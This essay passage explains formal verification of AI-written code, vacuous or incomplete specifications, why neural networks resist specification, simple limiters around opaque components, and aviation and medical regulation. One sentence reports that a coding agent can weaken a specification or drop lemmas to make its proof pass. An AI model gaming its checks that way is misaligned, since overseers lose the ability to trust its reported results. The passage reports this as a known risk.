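In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes then tried to break the program. kirancodes removed the theorems, so that Claude would not know about the proofs, and had Claude attack the program for a night. In 105 million runs with altered input, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that unpacks archives, which the agents had proved nothing about. A 156-byte file could crash that part by listing the size of its contents as several exabytes. The other bug was in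 Lean's runtime, the C++ code on which every Lean program depends.

A user can therefore have good reason to trust the program to return her data even if no person has read its code. She has to read one line, the theorem, and trust the proof checker, the compiler and the runtime. An engineer can have an agent rewrite the program to make it faster, and accept the new version if the agent proves the same theorem about it. She can predict that the program will return the data, and change it without losing that property, though she may be unable to explain why one file compresses better than another.

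The evolved leap-year formula is a smaller case. Both the formula and the written rule repeat every 400 years, so if they agree for 400 consecutive years, they always agree. After that check, a maintainer could use the formula safely without knowing why it contains a 48.

### The specification still needs a reader

A program that leaves data unchanged would also satisfy the zlib theorem, so the theorem alone does not show that the agents' version compresses anything. That version also passed zlib's test suite, which is better evidence that it does.

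Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, found the same weakness on a large scale. They reproduced a published method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, whose verifier accepted 99.1% of the results on one benchmark. But only 5.3% of the accepted programs stated anything about what the result should be, and only 1.9% tied that statement to a definition in the specification. For most of the others, the verifier had confirmed, for example, that the program would finish, but not that its answer was right. The method's developers had not required more than this, so the fault lies in reporting 99.1% as if it measured correctness.

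A specification can also require too little. For example, if the specification for a program that finds the largest number in a list requires only that the result be at least zero, a program that always returns 0 satisfies it. Vempaty and colleagues built a system to prevent missing specifications, but between 11% and 15% of its verified Rust programs failed hidden tests.

Experts make such mistakes too. Xie and colleagues had people review every specification in their benchmark, then tested most of them on deliberately wrong answers and found 60 that were incomplete. One, for a program that finds the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, accepted −9 and −8 as positions. Testing therefore still helps find errors in the specification. An agent can also weaken a specification to make its proof easier, so Kan and colleagues had to check separately that their agent had not dropped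 or altered any lemma.

Reading the specification can take much less time than reading everything else, but some specifications are long. In VeriContest the longest has 220 lines, compared with 334 for the longest program and 1,769 for the longest proof. The reader also needs to understand the conditions in which the program will be used. If a specification for Horizon had required it to record one delivery for every press of the Enter key, engineers could have proved that the program did this, and the subpostmaster serving Dalmellington would still have faced a false shortfall.

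### Why nobody can specify a pedestrian

An engineer would like to prove that a driving model's network reports a pedestrian whenever a camera image contains one. To state this formally, she would have to define "contains a pedestrian" in terms of pixel values, including people in wheelchairs and people half hidden by a van but excluding statues and posters. Engineers trained a network because nobody could write that definition, and if she could write it, she could run it as a program instead of the network.

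She can prove narrower properties, for example that the network's answer for a particular photograph stays the same if every pixel becomes up to 1% brighter or darker. But that proof doesn't cover other photographs, and the original answer may be wrong.

Proofs about networks are more useful when the inputs have a clear meaning. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved properties of networks designed to help drones avoid other aircraft. The inputs were distances, angles and speeds instead of pictures, so the researchers could state what a network should advise when another aircraft was in a certain position. Each network had only 300 units, but some proofs still took hours or days.

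### A simple limit around an opaque component

If engineers can't specify everything a component should do, they can often specify what it must never do and enforce that separately. Suppose a neural network chooses the doses for an insulin pump. Too much insulin can quickly kill a patient, so the engineers put a limiter between the network and the pump. The numbers here are invented:

```
if the glucose reading is missing or below 80   →  give nothing
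otherwise                                       →  give the network's dose, or

2 units minus the amount given

in the past hour, if that is less
```

Even if the network outputs a dose of a thousand units, the patient receives no more than 2 in any hour. An engineer can fully understand the lines of code that enforce this limit, and prove that the limit holds, without knowing anything about the network.

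The limiter protects the patient only against the danger it was written for. If the network always suggests zero insulin, the patient's glucose rises, so the pump also needs a simple fixed programme to fall back on. If the sensor shows 180 when the true value is 60, the limiter allows a dangerous dose. A doctor has to choose the limit, because 2 units an hour may be too much for a small child and too little for an adult after a meal. A tighter limit is safer but leaves the network less room to improve on a fixed rule.

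A limiter also reduces the number of tests needed. Suppose tests show that the network suggests an overdose at most once in 10,000 doses, and engineers judge the chance that the limiter has any fault to be at most one in 1,000. If the limiter is designed to stop every overdose, and the two risks are independent, the chance of an overdose reaching the patient is at most one in ten million per dose. Showing this by testing the network alone would take 30 million tests without a failure. The one in 1,000 is a judgement, though, and engineers can make it with some confidence only because the limiter is so simple.

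Engineers can't multiply the failure rates of two complex programs in this way. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which researchers ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone, so one program's failure makes another's more likely. A second neural network would therefore be a poor limiter for the first, especially if both learned from the same data.

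The method works best when a safe action is always available. A pump can stop for a while, but an aircraft in flight can't. Engineers can have a car check for anything solid within braking distance, which is simpler than identifying pedestrians. The car will then sometimes brake for a harmless object and can be hit from behind.

### What regulators accept

Regulators gave up measuring very high software reliability long before learned code reached aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini note that the one-in-a-billion requirement for airliners does not cover software faults. *Design for validation* reports that after Britain certified the Airbus A320, an early airliner that depended on digital flight controls, Brian Perry of the Civil Aviation Authority admitted that its software could not be fully verified. Instead of measuring reliability, regulators check how a company developed its software,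 as they do under DO-178C. This doesn't work well for a neural network, because nobody can trace a parameter back to a written requirement.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance in 2024 that focuses on training data. A company has to define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that its data cover them, and test the model on data kept out of training. The guidance covers models that assist people or work with them, but not models that act without human oversight or continue to learn in service. The agency accepts that a company may be unable to explain a model fully, but then expects other safeguards, such as monitoring the output and switching to a conventional backup. In late 2025 it proposed more detailed specifications along these lines.

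America's Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, many of which help doctors to interpret scans. It does not require manufacturers to explain the AI's parameters. Since 2024 its final guidance has also let them get advance approval for specified changes, such as retraining on new data, if they commit to a plan for testing each new version.

Testing works better for medical devices of this kind than for flight controls. A model that marks suspicious areas on a scan for a radiologist can be useful even if it misses one tumour in twenty. A manufacturer can measure a miss rate of that size with a few thousand scans with known diagnoses, as long as the scans come from patients and machines like those in the hospitals that will use the model.
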